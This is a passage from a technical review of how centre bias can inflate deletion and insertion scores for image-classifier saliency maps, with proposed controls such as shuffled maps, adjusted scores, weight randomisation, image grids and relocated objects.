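Here Pᵢ is the probability that the prediction gives to the location of fixation i, Bᵢ is the probability under the central blob, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. A prediction that doubles the blob's probability at every fixation gains one bit. The logarithm heavily penalises a near-zero value where people looked, which is why one viewer's sparse map scored −8.49. A classifier's saliency map isn't a probability distribution, so deletion and insertion tests can subtract the central blob's score but can't use the logarithm.

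One can also adjust the prediction instead of the score. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (Gide, Dodge and Karam, 2016) included a well-known gaze model both with and without its built-in centre preference to make the comparison fairer.

Bylinskii and colleagues point out that shuffled AUC penalises a model for including the centre bias, even though people do look there. Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, add that it can favour maps that avoid the centre. Most of the comparison points lie near the middle, so a map with low values there will rank many of them below an off-centre fixation. Some of those points may also coincide with places where people looked in the image under test, and a map then loses credit for a correct prediction. Jia and Bruce propose drawing the points only from the images whose fixations are distributed least like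 those of the image under test. In their experiments, this penalised central maps without penalising the fixated locations themselves.

*Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) extended the correction from single fixations to scanpaths, which are sequences of fixations. It used 9,116 small images from a dataset of people's gaze during object recognition. A policy of staring at the centre for all twelve fixations scored 0.300 on ScanMatch, a similarity measure on which a person's own scanpath scores 1 and staring at a corner scores 0.013.

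Their Gaze Consistency Score (GCS) puts four such measures on a common scale and subtracts what the central policy earns:

scaled M = (M − M_corner) / (M_human − M_corner)

GCS = average of (scaled M − scaled M_centre) + 0.1 × movement similarity

Movement similarity compares features such as path length and ranges from 0 to 1. Pan and colleagues applied GCS to a classifier that processes an image through a small moving window. The version with an 8-pixel window and a blurry view of its surroundings had the highest GCS, 0.029, and classified 58.5% of the images correctly. The most accurate version reached 65.3% but had a GCS of only 0.006. They conclude that the best classifier does not necessarily have the most human-like gaze.

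However, the best positive total may come entirely from movement similarity, which can add up to 0.1, more than three times that total. On two of the four measures, the version with the highest GCS did worse than looking only at the centre (835.5 against 702.2 on a distance where lower is better, and 0.401 against 1.145 on a measure where higher is better). It did slightly better on AUC, 0.681 against 0.652. The main experiment also used a single random seed. For deletion and insertion, it seems wiser to report the difference from the central map separately from any other quality of the map.

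### Shuffling the maps

The idea behind shuffled AUC can be applied to deletion and insertion tests by shuffling the maps instead of the fixations. One scores each map on its own image and on other images from the dataset. The gap is the difference between the two average scores. A map that is the same for every image has a gap of exactly zero.

In the nine-patch illustration, a perfect map ranks the patch with the evidence first and the other eight in random order. It scores 1 on its own image. Two images have their evidence in the same patch with probability

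0.36² + 4 × 0.10² + 4 × 0.06² = 0.184

and in that case the map from the other image also scores 1. Otherwise, the evidence falls at a random rank between 2 and 9, for an average score of 0.5. The shuffled score is therefore

0.184 × 1 + 0.816 × 0.5 = 0.592

and the gap is 0.408. A random order would score 0.556, so even a perfect method's shuffled maps keep a small advantage from position.

For an additive classifier, the gap between the original and shuffled maps equals the covariance part of the gain derived earlier, and the shuffled maps' advantage over a random order equals the part due to average position. For a real network, this split is only approximate. However, the shuffled maps have the same shapes and texture as the originals, so neither compactness nor smoothness can explain much of the gap.

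The mean map gives a stricter comparison than a single shuffled map. Averaging the perfect method's maps over many images ranks the central patch first, then the sides, then the corners, so the mean map is the same as the central map and scores 0.716. A single shuffled map scores only 0.592 because one image's map is a poor estimate of the average. The gaze results show the same order, with 0.78 for the central blob and 0.68 for another image's fixation map. A positive gap over a shuffled map therefore doesn't imply that a method would beat the central map.

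If the partner image belongs to a different class, some of the gap may come from differences between classes, such as birds sitting higher in the picture than fish. Pairing images within a class removes most of that effect. It is also a harder test for a learned explainer that highlights the usual part of an object for its class, although such an explainer would still pass if it adjusted to the object's position in each image.

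An edge map would probably pass the shuffling test as well. Its outlines fit only its own image, so it should score better on that image than on others, even though an edge detector never runs the classifier. This test detects maps that ignore the image, so a separate test is needed to detect maps that ignore the network.

### An adjusted score

The other comparison adapts the idea of information gain. It measures how far a method gets from the central map towards the best possible order:

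adjusted score = (S − S_central) / (S_best − S_central)

A method that merely equals the central map scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The formula works for deletion without any change, because the numerator and the denominator both change sign. Applied to the nine patches, it gives quite different results from the gap:

| Map | Insertion, own image | Insertion, shuffled | Gap | Adjusted score |
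|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Finds the evidence in 20% of images, otherwise central order | 0.772 | 0.691 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Finds the evidence in 20% of images, otherwise random order | 0.644 | 0.563 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| Centre always first, evidence next | 0.929 | 0.681 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Evidence first, but centre always last | 0.680 | 0.433 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Central | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0 | 0 |
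| Random | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0 | −0.56 |

The two methods that find the evidence in 20% of the images have the same gap, as they should, because their maps carry the same amount of information about individual images. Their adjusted scores differ because one of them also uses the average. A negative adjusted score therefore means only that a fixed blob would have done better on this test, and the map may still be informative.

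The rows for methods that always rank the centre first or last show how the objection to shuffled AUC applies here. The gap neither rewards nor penalises a method for avoiding the centre. A method that ranks the centre last in every image, even when all the evidence is there, has the same gap as one that ranks it first. The adjusted score is −0.13 for the method that ranks the centre last and 0.75 for the one that ranks it first, so it makes sense to report both the gap and the adjusted score along with the raw scores.

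S_best is hard to compute because even a 7 × 7 grid has 49 patches, which can be restored in far too many orders to try them all. A greedy search can estimate it by restoring whichever patch raises the class probability most, then repeating this with the remaining patches. This takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 classifier runs per image. The estimate may be lower than the true best, which would make the denominator too small and push the adjusted score too far from zero in either direction.

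Searching over patches instead of single pixels also makes the best order less able to exploit scattered patterns. A paper should use the same estimate for every method it compares and state how it made that estimate, because a stronger search lowers every positive score.

The denominator can also be zero. In the earlier case where any one of the four object patches was enough for the classifier, the central map already had a perfect insertion score of 1, so no method could improve on it, although the deletion test still left room for improvement. It is safer to average the scores over all the images before dividing, since a few images on which the central map is nearly perfect would otherwise dominate the result.

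### Running the comparison

A comparison along these lines needs no new software beyond an existing deletion and insertion test:

1. Choose the images, class, replacement value and step size before looking at any scores.
2. Compute the method's map for each image, and make the controls at the same resolution.
3. Run deletion and insertion with every map on every image. For random and shuffled maps, average several draws per image.
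4. For each control, subtract its score from the method's score on the same image, which gives a list of differences d.
5. Report the mean difference with a 95% confidence interval, mean(d) ± 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of images.
6. Report the shuffling gap and the adjusted score, and say how S_best was estimated. For their intervals, resample the images many times and recalculate.

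The subtraction in step 4 matters because some images are easier than others. If the classifier is confident about an image, its probability tends to stay high for longer under any map, so the scores of two maps usually rise and fall together across images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* and *EvalAttAI* both give 95% intervals for each method separately, but those intervals include the variation between images that the subtraction would remove.

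Grad-CAM and Xu-Darme and colleagues' central map differ by 1.9 points on deletion, but whether the 95% interval for that difference includes zero depends on how strongly the two maps' scores correlate across images. If the scores were uncorrelated, the interval would run from about −1.2 to 5.1. With a correlation of 0.9, it would run from 0.9 to 3.0. The interval would exclude zero at any correlation above about 0.62, but the correlation can't be calculated from the published averages.

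### Randomising the network's weights

None of the comparisons so far shows that a map depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this directly by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, recomputing the saliency maps and comparing them with the originals. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining anything the network learned.

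They did this in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the final layer, then the final two, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained. They measured similarity mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Rank correlation suits deletion and insertion because those tests also use only the order of the pixels.

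The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM barely changed, even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the image stays visible regardless of the gradient. Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on whether pixels are sorted by signed or absolute value, and the check should use the same sorting as the deletion test.

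Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly reassigned labels until they memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like in general, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

A central map and an edge map both fail the two tests because neither map changes, so its correlation with the original is exactly 1. A random map passes if it uses new random numbers each time, because two random orders are unrelated. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't show whether the map ranks the right pixels first. Mandal and colleagues ran the check on their plant network, and the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform when the last layers were random. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't explain the poor deletion score.

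A good deletion or insertion score doesn't guarantee that a method will pass the randomisation test. In Elliott and colleagues' comparison, guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient on both scores, although only the plain gradient passes that test.

Centrality can also distort the randomisation test. If a method's maps are usually central for both the trained and the random network, they will correlate to some extent even if they have nothing else in common. A useful reference is the correlation between the trained network's maps for two different images. If the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps falls to about that level, it probably reflects a shared tendency to highlight certain positions.

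One can combine the two kinds of test by running deletion and insertion on maps from a randomised network. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) did this in *Smooth Deep Saliency* with a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet images. They applied DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an image and a reference back through the network, at an early layer. The class probabilities presumably came from the trained network, because an untrained one gives almost every class the same low probability throughout. Both scores generally got worse as they randomised more layers, which they take to confirm that the maps depend on what the network learned.

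On deletion, however, maps from the completely randomised network still did slightly better than random maps. The random maps were noise drawn at the layer's own resolution and then enlarged, so a difference in coarseness probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the architecture has some influence. This could happen because, as Adebayo and colleagues showed, even a single layer of random convolutions can produce maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. A preference for certain positions is another possibility.

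Shuffling the maps between images could help to separate these explanations. If the randomised network's maps scored just as well on other images, their advantage would have to come from position or general shape. If they lost the advantage, they must have picked up something from the image itself, such as its edges. In both cases, comparing the trained network's maps with the randomised network's maps shows more about the effect of learning than comparing them with noise.

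## Moving the evidence away from the centre

Besides using control maps, which leave the test images unchanged, evaluators can alter the images so that the evidence no longer lies where a central map is highest.

### Central maps from untrained networks

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), attributes part of the resemblance between saliency maps from trained and randomised networks to a centre bias that convolutional networks have before any training.

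In ablations, which change one part of a design at a time, the researchers traced the preference to components such as zero padding and the growth of the receptive field from layer to layer. The preference appeared in networks with random weights, even when the inputs were also random, so it requires neither training nor centred photographs. Vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons, whose layers connect every input to every unit, largely lacked it. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and does not name the attribution methods. It is therefore unclear how many points of a deletion or insertion score the preference could explain.

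*A Random CNN Sees Objects* interprets similar behaviour differently. It reports that an untrained convolutional network can localise objects surprisingly well, and concludes that such networks naturally focus on objects. When the object is in the middle of the photograph, a network that favours objects and one that favours the centre produce much the same map.

The ICML paper's corner-shift benchmark relocates the object, so it can distinguish a bias towards the centre from a tendency to highlight objects. A Center-Shift Index then measures how the saliency redistributes, although the abstract doesn't give its formula. Training could partly shift saliency towards the object, but the architecture still dominated the maps from randomised networks. This favours centre bias as the main explanation, but an untrained network could still have a weaker tendency to highlight objects.

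An experiment on networks that predict where drivers look also supports the padding explanation. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) trained several networks with the same number of parameters but different receptive fields. Networks with larger receptive fields learned the biased target map better, which fits the explanation because zeros at the border can reveal a unit's position if its receptive field reaches them. With random cropping during training, none of the networks learned the map, because the padding is added after the crop and its position relative to the target keeps changing. Random crops would be a simple precaution for a learned explainer too.

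*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides indirect evidence for transformers. It trained linear classifiers to tell from a patch's features whether the patch belonged to an object or the background. Position alone was a good predictor, but features from pretrained networks did far better than position, and features from untrained networks did much worse. An untrained transformer's features apparently don't make even a patch's position easy to use. This is consistent with the ICML result, although the experiment measured features rather than saliency maps. A transformer can still acquire a centre bias from its training images, as CLIP models seem to have done.

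### Image grids

Another way to move the evidence is to make one large picture out of several smaller ones. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 grids of ImageNet pictures. In the existing test that they started from, the Grid Pointing Game, every tile shows a different class. The attribution method explains one of those classes, and its score is

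L = positive saliency in the target tile / positive saliency in the whole grid

A map with all its positive saliency in the target tile scores 1, and a uniform map on an n × n grid scores 1/n². On a 2 × 2 grid, a central map of any width σ also scores 1/4, because it is symmetrical and its peak lies where the four tiles meet.

A 3 × 3 grid has a tile in the middle, and this brings the bias back. The score uses the map's values as well as their order, so here σ matters. For the Gaussian central map, the shares are:

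| σ, as a share of the grid's width | Target in the middle tile | Target in a side tile | Target in a corner tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.669 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| 1/4 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.058 |
| 1/2 | 0.146 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| (uniform map) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

A narrow central map gets six times the uniform map's score if the target is in the middle and almost nothing if it is in a corner. If the target occupies each of the nine positions equally often, the map's average score is exactly 1/9, because its nine shares add up to 1. The same reasoning applies to any fixed map on any grid, so balancing the target positions matters more than avoiding odd grids.

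Balancing the tiles doesn't fully remove a central map's advantage on deletion and insertion, even on a 2 × 2 grid. Suppose the classifier is additive and all the evidence is at the midpoint of the target tile. About 39% of the grid's pixels are closer to the grid's centre than that midpoint is, so the central map restores the evidence after about 39% of the steps. Its insertion score is 0.61, while a random order averages 0.50. Tiling does shrink the advantage considerably, since the central map would score 1 on a single picture with its evidence at the midpoint. A grid experiment that uses these scores still needs control maps.

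The Grid Pointing Game can also penalise a map for being faithful. Rao and colleagues show a grid with dogs of two species in opposite corners. The classifier's score for one species also depends on features of the other dog, so a faithful map should highlight both. To remove this ambiguity, they built a setting called DiFull. Each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. A pixel in one tile then cannot affect the output for another, so any saliency outside the target tile must be wrong.

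The evaluation covered VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. It used only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. In DiFull, the top left and bottom right tiles showed the same class. A method that highlights everything typical of a class, whether or not the output depends on it, would highlight both tiles.

On DiFull, Grad-CAM assigned saliency to tiles disconnected from the output. It uses a single weight per feature map for the whole grid, so it cannot distinguish two tiles that activate the same features. The gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly because the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected tile is zero. Yet the same methods did poorly on the ordinary grid when applied to the input pixels, where positive saliency was nearly as likely outside the target tile as inside it. A high DiFull score therefore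 shows little more than that a method does not assign saliency to disconnected tiles. RISE, whose random masks often cover parts of several tiles, localised well for about half of the images and gave noisy maps for the rest.

Smoothness also affects the grid scores. On the ordinary grid, which measured 448 × 448 pixels, blurring the integrated gradients maps for VGG11 with a Gaussian 257 pixels wide raised their scores above Grad-CAM's. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead came from comparing a coarse map of the last layer with a noisy map of the input.

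Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot judge the saliency within the target tile. A map consisting of a single bump in the middle of that tile scores 1, although it contains no information about which part of the picture mattered. Grids can therefore show whether a method finds the right tile, but they cannot detect a centrality bias inside each tile.

### Grouping images by the object's position

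Researchers can separately evaluate ordinary photographs with off-centre subjects. Salient object detection, which tries to outline the most conspicuous object in a picture, offers a precedent. *Salient Object Detection* (2015) compared models on 1,000 pictures with little or no centre bias. It describes the usual alternative, adding a central Gaussian to every model's output, as potentially unfair because several models already had some centre bias built in. The pointing game's difficult subset has a similar purpose, but its images aren't selected by the object's position.

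For deletion and insertion, the procedure could be:

1. Transform the annotated boxes to match the cropped image that the classifier receives.
2. For a 224 × 224 image, calculate each object's distance from the centre as max(|x − 112|, |y − 112|)/112, where (x, y) is the midpoint of its box.
3. Divide the images into groups by distance, and divide each group again by object size. Otherwise the outer groups, which contain few large objects, would differ in size as well as position.
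4. In every group, score the method, the central map, a random map and a shuffled map taken from another image in the same group.
5. Report the differences for each group with their confidence intervals.

The nine-patch illustration shows what to expect. These are the insertion scores when the evidence is in the centre patch, a side patch or a corner patch:

| Map | Centre | Side | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
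| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the evidence in 20% of images, otherwise central order | 1 | 0.778 | 0.422 |
| Finds the evidence in 20% of images, otherwise random order | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Central | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Random | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

When the evidence is in the centre, the central map is perfect, so no method can beat it. When the evidence is in the corners, the map does much worse than a random order, so beating it means nothing. The change in a method's own score from group to group is the most informative result. A steep decline towards the corners, like that in the second row, suggests that the method defaults to the centre when it doesn't find the evidence.

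The shuffled maps correct for this fallback. If the partner image is also from the corner group and the four corners are equally likely, both methods with a 20% success rate have a gap of 0.075, even though their scores are 0.422 and 0.644. The gap is smaller than in the full dataset because the partner's evidence is more often in the same place.

Results on real data will be less clear. An object's position only approximates the position of the evidence, and the outer groups will be small in a dataset like ImageNet. Photographs with the subject near the edge may also differ in other ways, such as having the subject partly cut off or sharing the picture with something else.

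### Following a moved object

Moving the object within the same picture avoids many of these differences. The cleanest way is to paste it elsewhere on its original background, as Fatima and colleagues did. But pasting can leave visible seams, so some researchers crop the original photograph differently instead.

*AIM* (2025) used such crops to check whether its learned masks for bird photographs simply favoured the centre. The researchers cropped each picture at one of four off-centre positions, chosen at random. They warn that the crop can leave only the bird's legs, which makes the picture much harder to classify.

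How far a crop can move an object off centre without cutting into it depends on the photograph. In a 3:2 picture resized to 384 × 256 pixels, a 224-pixel crop can shift up to 80 pixels to either side of the middle. At the full shift, a centred object appears 71% of the way from the crop's centre to its edge, but any object wider than 64 pixels, which includes most of those in ImageNet, is partly cut off.

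A simple measure of whether the map follows the object is

F = (c′ − c) · v / |v|²

where c and c′ are the average positions of the saliency before and after the move, weighted by the map's values, and v is the displacement of the object. A central map gives F = 0, and a map that moves entirely with the object gives F = 1. If 60% of the saliency moves with the object and the rest stays in place, F is 0.6.

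Deletion and insertion can test the same thing more directly by scoring three maps on the altered image: a new map computed for it, the original map shifted along with the object, and the original map left in place. If the classifier uses the same features in both positions, the shifted map should do about as well as the new one, and both should do better than the map left in place. For a central map, the new map and the one left in place are identical, so their scores must be too.

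An edge map would pass these tests and the shuffling test, and so would an object detector that never runs the classifier. Randomising the network's weights is therefore still necessary.

### When the classifier changes too

The main objection to moving objects is that the classifier may treat the altered image differently. It is often less accurate on off-centre objects, so a map may change because the classifier now uses different evidence. A faithful map may therefore not follow the object. If the classifier no longer recognises a dog moved to the corner and relies on the grass in the middle, the map should highlight the grass.

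Szabó and Horváth found signs of such changes in U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel of an image. They trained some networks with objects only in the middle and others with objects only near the edges, then compared the saliency maps for centred and shifted objects. The maps changed sharply when an object reached the edge, but only in the networks trained on central objects. Both kinds of network underwent the same test, so the displacement alone cannot explain the difference. Training must have affected how the networks responded to an object at the edge, and the maps reflected this.

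One remedy is to keep only the images whose predicted class stays the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, required this in their benchmark of saliency map stability. They altered about 70,000 images in five ways, including a 20-pixel horizontal shift with the exposed strip filled with zeros. If the top class changed, they excluded the pair of images from the stability score and counted it separately. The share of pairs that remains is the retention rate.

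Their published retention rates conflict, so they give no usable estimate of how many ImageNet predictions stay the same after a shift. One table lists an average of 0.1% for the shift over all networks and datasets, with a maximum of 0.6%. Another lists an average of 63.3% for ImageNet over all five alterations. But the maximum rates in the first table, which cover every dataset, average only 40.8%, so the ImageNet average cannot be 63.3% if both tables are labelled correctly. The rates for the other two datasets are weak evidence about a normal classifier in any case, because the CIFAR-10 images went through networks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for MS-COCO the researchers attached a new output layer without fine-tuning the network.

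Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's stability score was also not designed to detect a central map, and is unsuitable for it. The score averages three measures of similarity between the maps from before and after the image is altered, without first shifting the original map to match the altered image. A fixed central map would therefore score a perfect 1, while a detailed map that followed the object exactly would score lower. Grad-CAM was the most stable of the four methods, scoring 0.722 on ImageNet against 0.457 for integrated gradients. They attribute this partly to its coarse 7 × 7 grid, which absorbs small changes. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, and the object moved by less than that. They also state that a stable map can still highlight irrelevant features.

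The filter is useful, provided the original map is shifted with the image before the comparison. Choosing the shift distance involves a trade-off. Ignoring the borders, the overlap between a Gaussian bump and a copy shifted by t pixels is exp(−t²/4σ²), where 1 means identical. With σ = 56 pixels, the overlap is 0.97 after a shift of 20 pixels and 0.60 after 80. A short shift therefore hardly distinguishes a central map from one that follows the object, but a long shift is likely to change more predictions.

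Keeping only the surviving predictions also changes which images the test covers. Suppose that half of 1,000 images contain large objects and half contain small ones, and that the prediction survives the move in 90% of the large-object images and 40% of the small-object images. Of the 650 images that remain, 450 contain large objects, which raises their share from 50% to 69%. This favours a central map, and images where the classifier depends strongly on position are the most likely to drop out. Reporting the results separately by object size, or weighting the sizes back to their original proportions, corrects part of this but cannot recover a group in which no prediction survived.

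A prediction may also stay the same after the move because it never depended on the object. Running the classifier on the filled-in background alone can check this. If the class doesn't change, the map can't be expected to follow the object, and the picture is unsuitable for this test.

Moving the evidence can lower the probability of the correct class even when the classifier still predicts it. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45 after the move, and every later value in the deletion test is halved too, the deletion score halves. The map then looks better only because the classifier is less confident. Dividing each score by the probability for its intact image removes the effect in this simple case. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter that would also exclude images for which the classifier's confidence changes too much, but that would make the selection problem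 worse.

Synthetic images avoid some of these difficulties, because a researcher can train the network on objects in every position before testing it. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a program that draws simple cells in nine shapes, plus an empty class, at chosen coordinates. It also draws a reference map for each image, with a value of 0.9 for the features that distinguish the classes, such as a bar across a round cell, and 0.4 for the rest of the cell. If small objects appear evenly across the training and test pictures, the mean importance map should be nearly flat, and a central map should gain little from its position. The reference map still depends on human judgement about which features distinguish the classes. If a network recognised the bar from one of its ends, a faithful map of that network would score lower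 because it would not match the reference.

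## Whether better pixel removal solves the problem

Critics of deletion and insertion usually object, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, that the class probability may fall because the altered picture looks unnatural rather than because evidence is missing. Researchers have proposed several repairs for this problem, which is distinct from centrality bias. If one of them also stopped central maps from scoring well, there would be less need for control maps and relocated objects.

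### How much depends on the replacement value

*Back to the Baseline* tested the complaint on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50, using 11 replacement values that included black, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the replacement value. The insertion ranking was much more stable, though it was less stable for a vision transformer.

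The stable score has its own problem. The researchers measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance between its network features and those of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The shapes of the curves help explain the difference. A good deletion curve drops sharply within a few steps, so most of its area comes from nearly intact pictures, whereas a good insertion curve rises early and stays high, so much of its area comes while most of the picture is still missing. The researchers conclude that insertion favours maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data. A central map may do this well because it restores one solid piece of the photograph.

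Even a linear classifier has no single best map. Let its output be Σ βᵢxᵢ + b, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i and βᵢ is its weight. Replacing xᵢ with a value v lowers the output by

βᵢ(xᵢ − v)

and the best deletion order starts with the largest fall. If v is black (zero), the best order sorts pixels by βᵢxᵢ, as integrated gradients and RISE do for a linear classifier. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, xᵢ drops out and only the weight matters. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights, are then optimal. The proof seems to have a sign wrong. Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the most negative weights. But the broader conclusion holds, because the best order still depends on how the test alters the pixels.

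The formula also shows that no fixed map, including a central one, can beat a random order if v is the average value of pixel i over the dataset and the test scores every image on the same class. The average fall is then zero at every position. But the usual test scores each image on its own class. Pictures of birds differ from the average picture mainly where the birds are, and a good classifier's weights for "bird" respond to that difference, so the average fall is positive there. If the birds are usually in the middle, a central map again beats a random order.

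The proposed remedy is a replacement image that gives the classifier no evidence for any class. A black image may not meet this condition. The ResNet-50 confidently assigned classes to most of the plain replacement images, and the replacement values that removed more information also tended to produce stranger pictures. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve the problem either, because if a classifier recognises huskies by snow, the generative model may fill the removed background with more snow.

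The researchers therefore computed one replacement image for each classifier:

φ* = argmin ‖f(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

Here r holds the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, φ holds the phases, which determine where light and dark fall, F⁻¹ turns the two into an image, and f is the network up to its last layer. The search adjusts the phases to bring the activations as close to zero as possible. The resulting image gave a better trade-off than the fixed values, although the search may miss the best solution. The search also optimises only the complete replacement image, so the network may not respond to a mixture of this image and a photograph as it would to a natural image.

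### Clean removal still removes the middle

A better replacement value doesn't change where the evidence is, so a central map can still beat a random order. A perfect replacement value would remove the evidence at one location and change nothing else. Removal already works this way in the additive classifier with nine patches, which has no unnatural images. The central map still beat a random order there because the evidence was usually in or near the middle.

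This is an argument, and there seem to be no published measurements of how a central map scores under any of the repairs discussed below. Stassin and colleagues scored a central map, but only with four simple replacement values.

Cleaner removal could even improve a central map's rank. When removed pixels are replaced with black, scattered maps score better on deletion than they should, because they damage the whole picture. In the breast MRI study, the random map fell clearly behind the real methods once the researchers stopped blacking out patches. A central map benefits little from this effect, so it should gain on scattered maps when cleaner removal eliminates it.

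### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives the classifier a chance to get used to the holes:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training, validation and test sets.
2. Remove a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the most salient.
3. Train a new network on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

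In the nine-patch illustration, removing one patch in central order leaves the evidence visible in 64% of the images, compared with 89% for a random order. After five patches, the figures are 24% and 44%. Retraining can't recover evidence that has been removed, so the central map still scores better than a random order.

The central map's lead over a random order could be large on real images. If a central map removes 90% of a 224 × 224 picture, only four corner pieces of about 1,250 pixels each remain. A random order leaves the same number of pixels, about as many as in a 71 × 71 thumbnail, but spreads them over the whole picture. A network trained on pictures with randomly removed pixels could probably still recognise many of the objects.

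ROAR might even score a central map above a faithful one. A map that follows the outline of a bird cuts a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognise that shape. A central map cuts the same hole in every picture, so the network can't use the hole's shape to identify the class. ROAR also measures the accuracy of the retrained network rather than the one the map was supposed to explain. That accuracy shows where the dataset has useful information, which on ImageNet is often the middle of the picture, whatever the original classifier used.

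Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another distortion in ROAR. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods did worse than random removal. Their explanation is that pixels with negative attributions come last in the removal order, so they stay in the picture. These pixels often belong to features that the correct class shares with another class, and the retrained network can learn to rely on them.

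One of their remedies is to sort pixels by the size of the attribution and ignore its sign. Another is to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so higher accuracy is better. They also fine-tune only the network's last layer, which leaves most of the original network unchanged. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

A central map has no negative attributions that could hurt its score. Its score is harder to predict on the version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels. At 90% removal, a central map keeps a disc of radius 40 pixels, while a random order keeps the equivalent of the thumbnail. A large object might be easier to recognise from the thumbnail, and a small one in the middle from the disc.

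Cai and colleagues used random removal as their only control. As evidence for their remedies, they cite the fact that integrated gradients came first on all three small datasets, as they expected from theory. But the reference image in integrated gradients matched the replacement value in the test, and the linear case shows that such a match can favour a method. This result also did not hold for a transformer on ImageNet, where integrated gradients did little better than random removal.

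### Hiding the outline of the hole

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022 to keep the shape of the removed region from revealing the class. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

Filling in missing pixels by averaging their neighbours works much better for scattered holes than for compact ones. If a random order has removed half of the pixels, the chance that all eight neighbours of a missing pixel are also missing is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, so averaging can restore much of the picture. A central disc that covers 10% of a 224 × 224 picture contains about 5,000 pixels, of which only about 300 touch the visible part. Averaging fills the disc with a smooth blur, and any object inside it is still gone. ROAD should therefore take away much of a random map's deletion credit but very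 little of a central map's.

Published rankings fit this reasoning. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. These are some of the ranks for images, combined over three datasets and three networks:

| Method | Type of map | Rank on deletion | Rank on ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Fine detail | 1 | 12 |
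| DeepLIFT | Fine detail | 2 | 14 |
| Gradient times input | Fine detail | 5 | 15 |
| Guided backpropagation | Fine detail | 8 | 17 |
| Grad-CAM | Smooth blobs | 12 | 4 |
| Score-CAM | Smooth blobs | 13 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Smooth blobs | 14 | 5 |

Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.18. A method's rank on deletion therefore barely predicts its rank on ROAD, although both tests are meant to measure faithfulness.

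The two groups in the table swapped places when the removal method changed, and the smooth maps, which moved up, are the ones that most resemble a central map in shape. But they may do better on ROAD partly because they are more faithful, and the two tests may also differ in settings other than the removal method.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, delete a single patch from each image instead of removing a long sequence of pixels. For their in-domain single deletion score (IDSDS), they first train the classifier on images with one patch missing, so that it is used to such images. They then delete each patch separately and calculate the rank correlation between the drops in the output and the patches' attributions. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, so the missing patch can't reveal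 the class.

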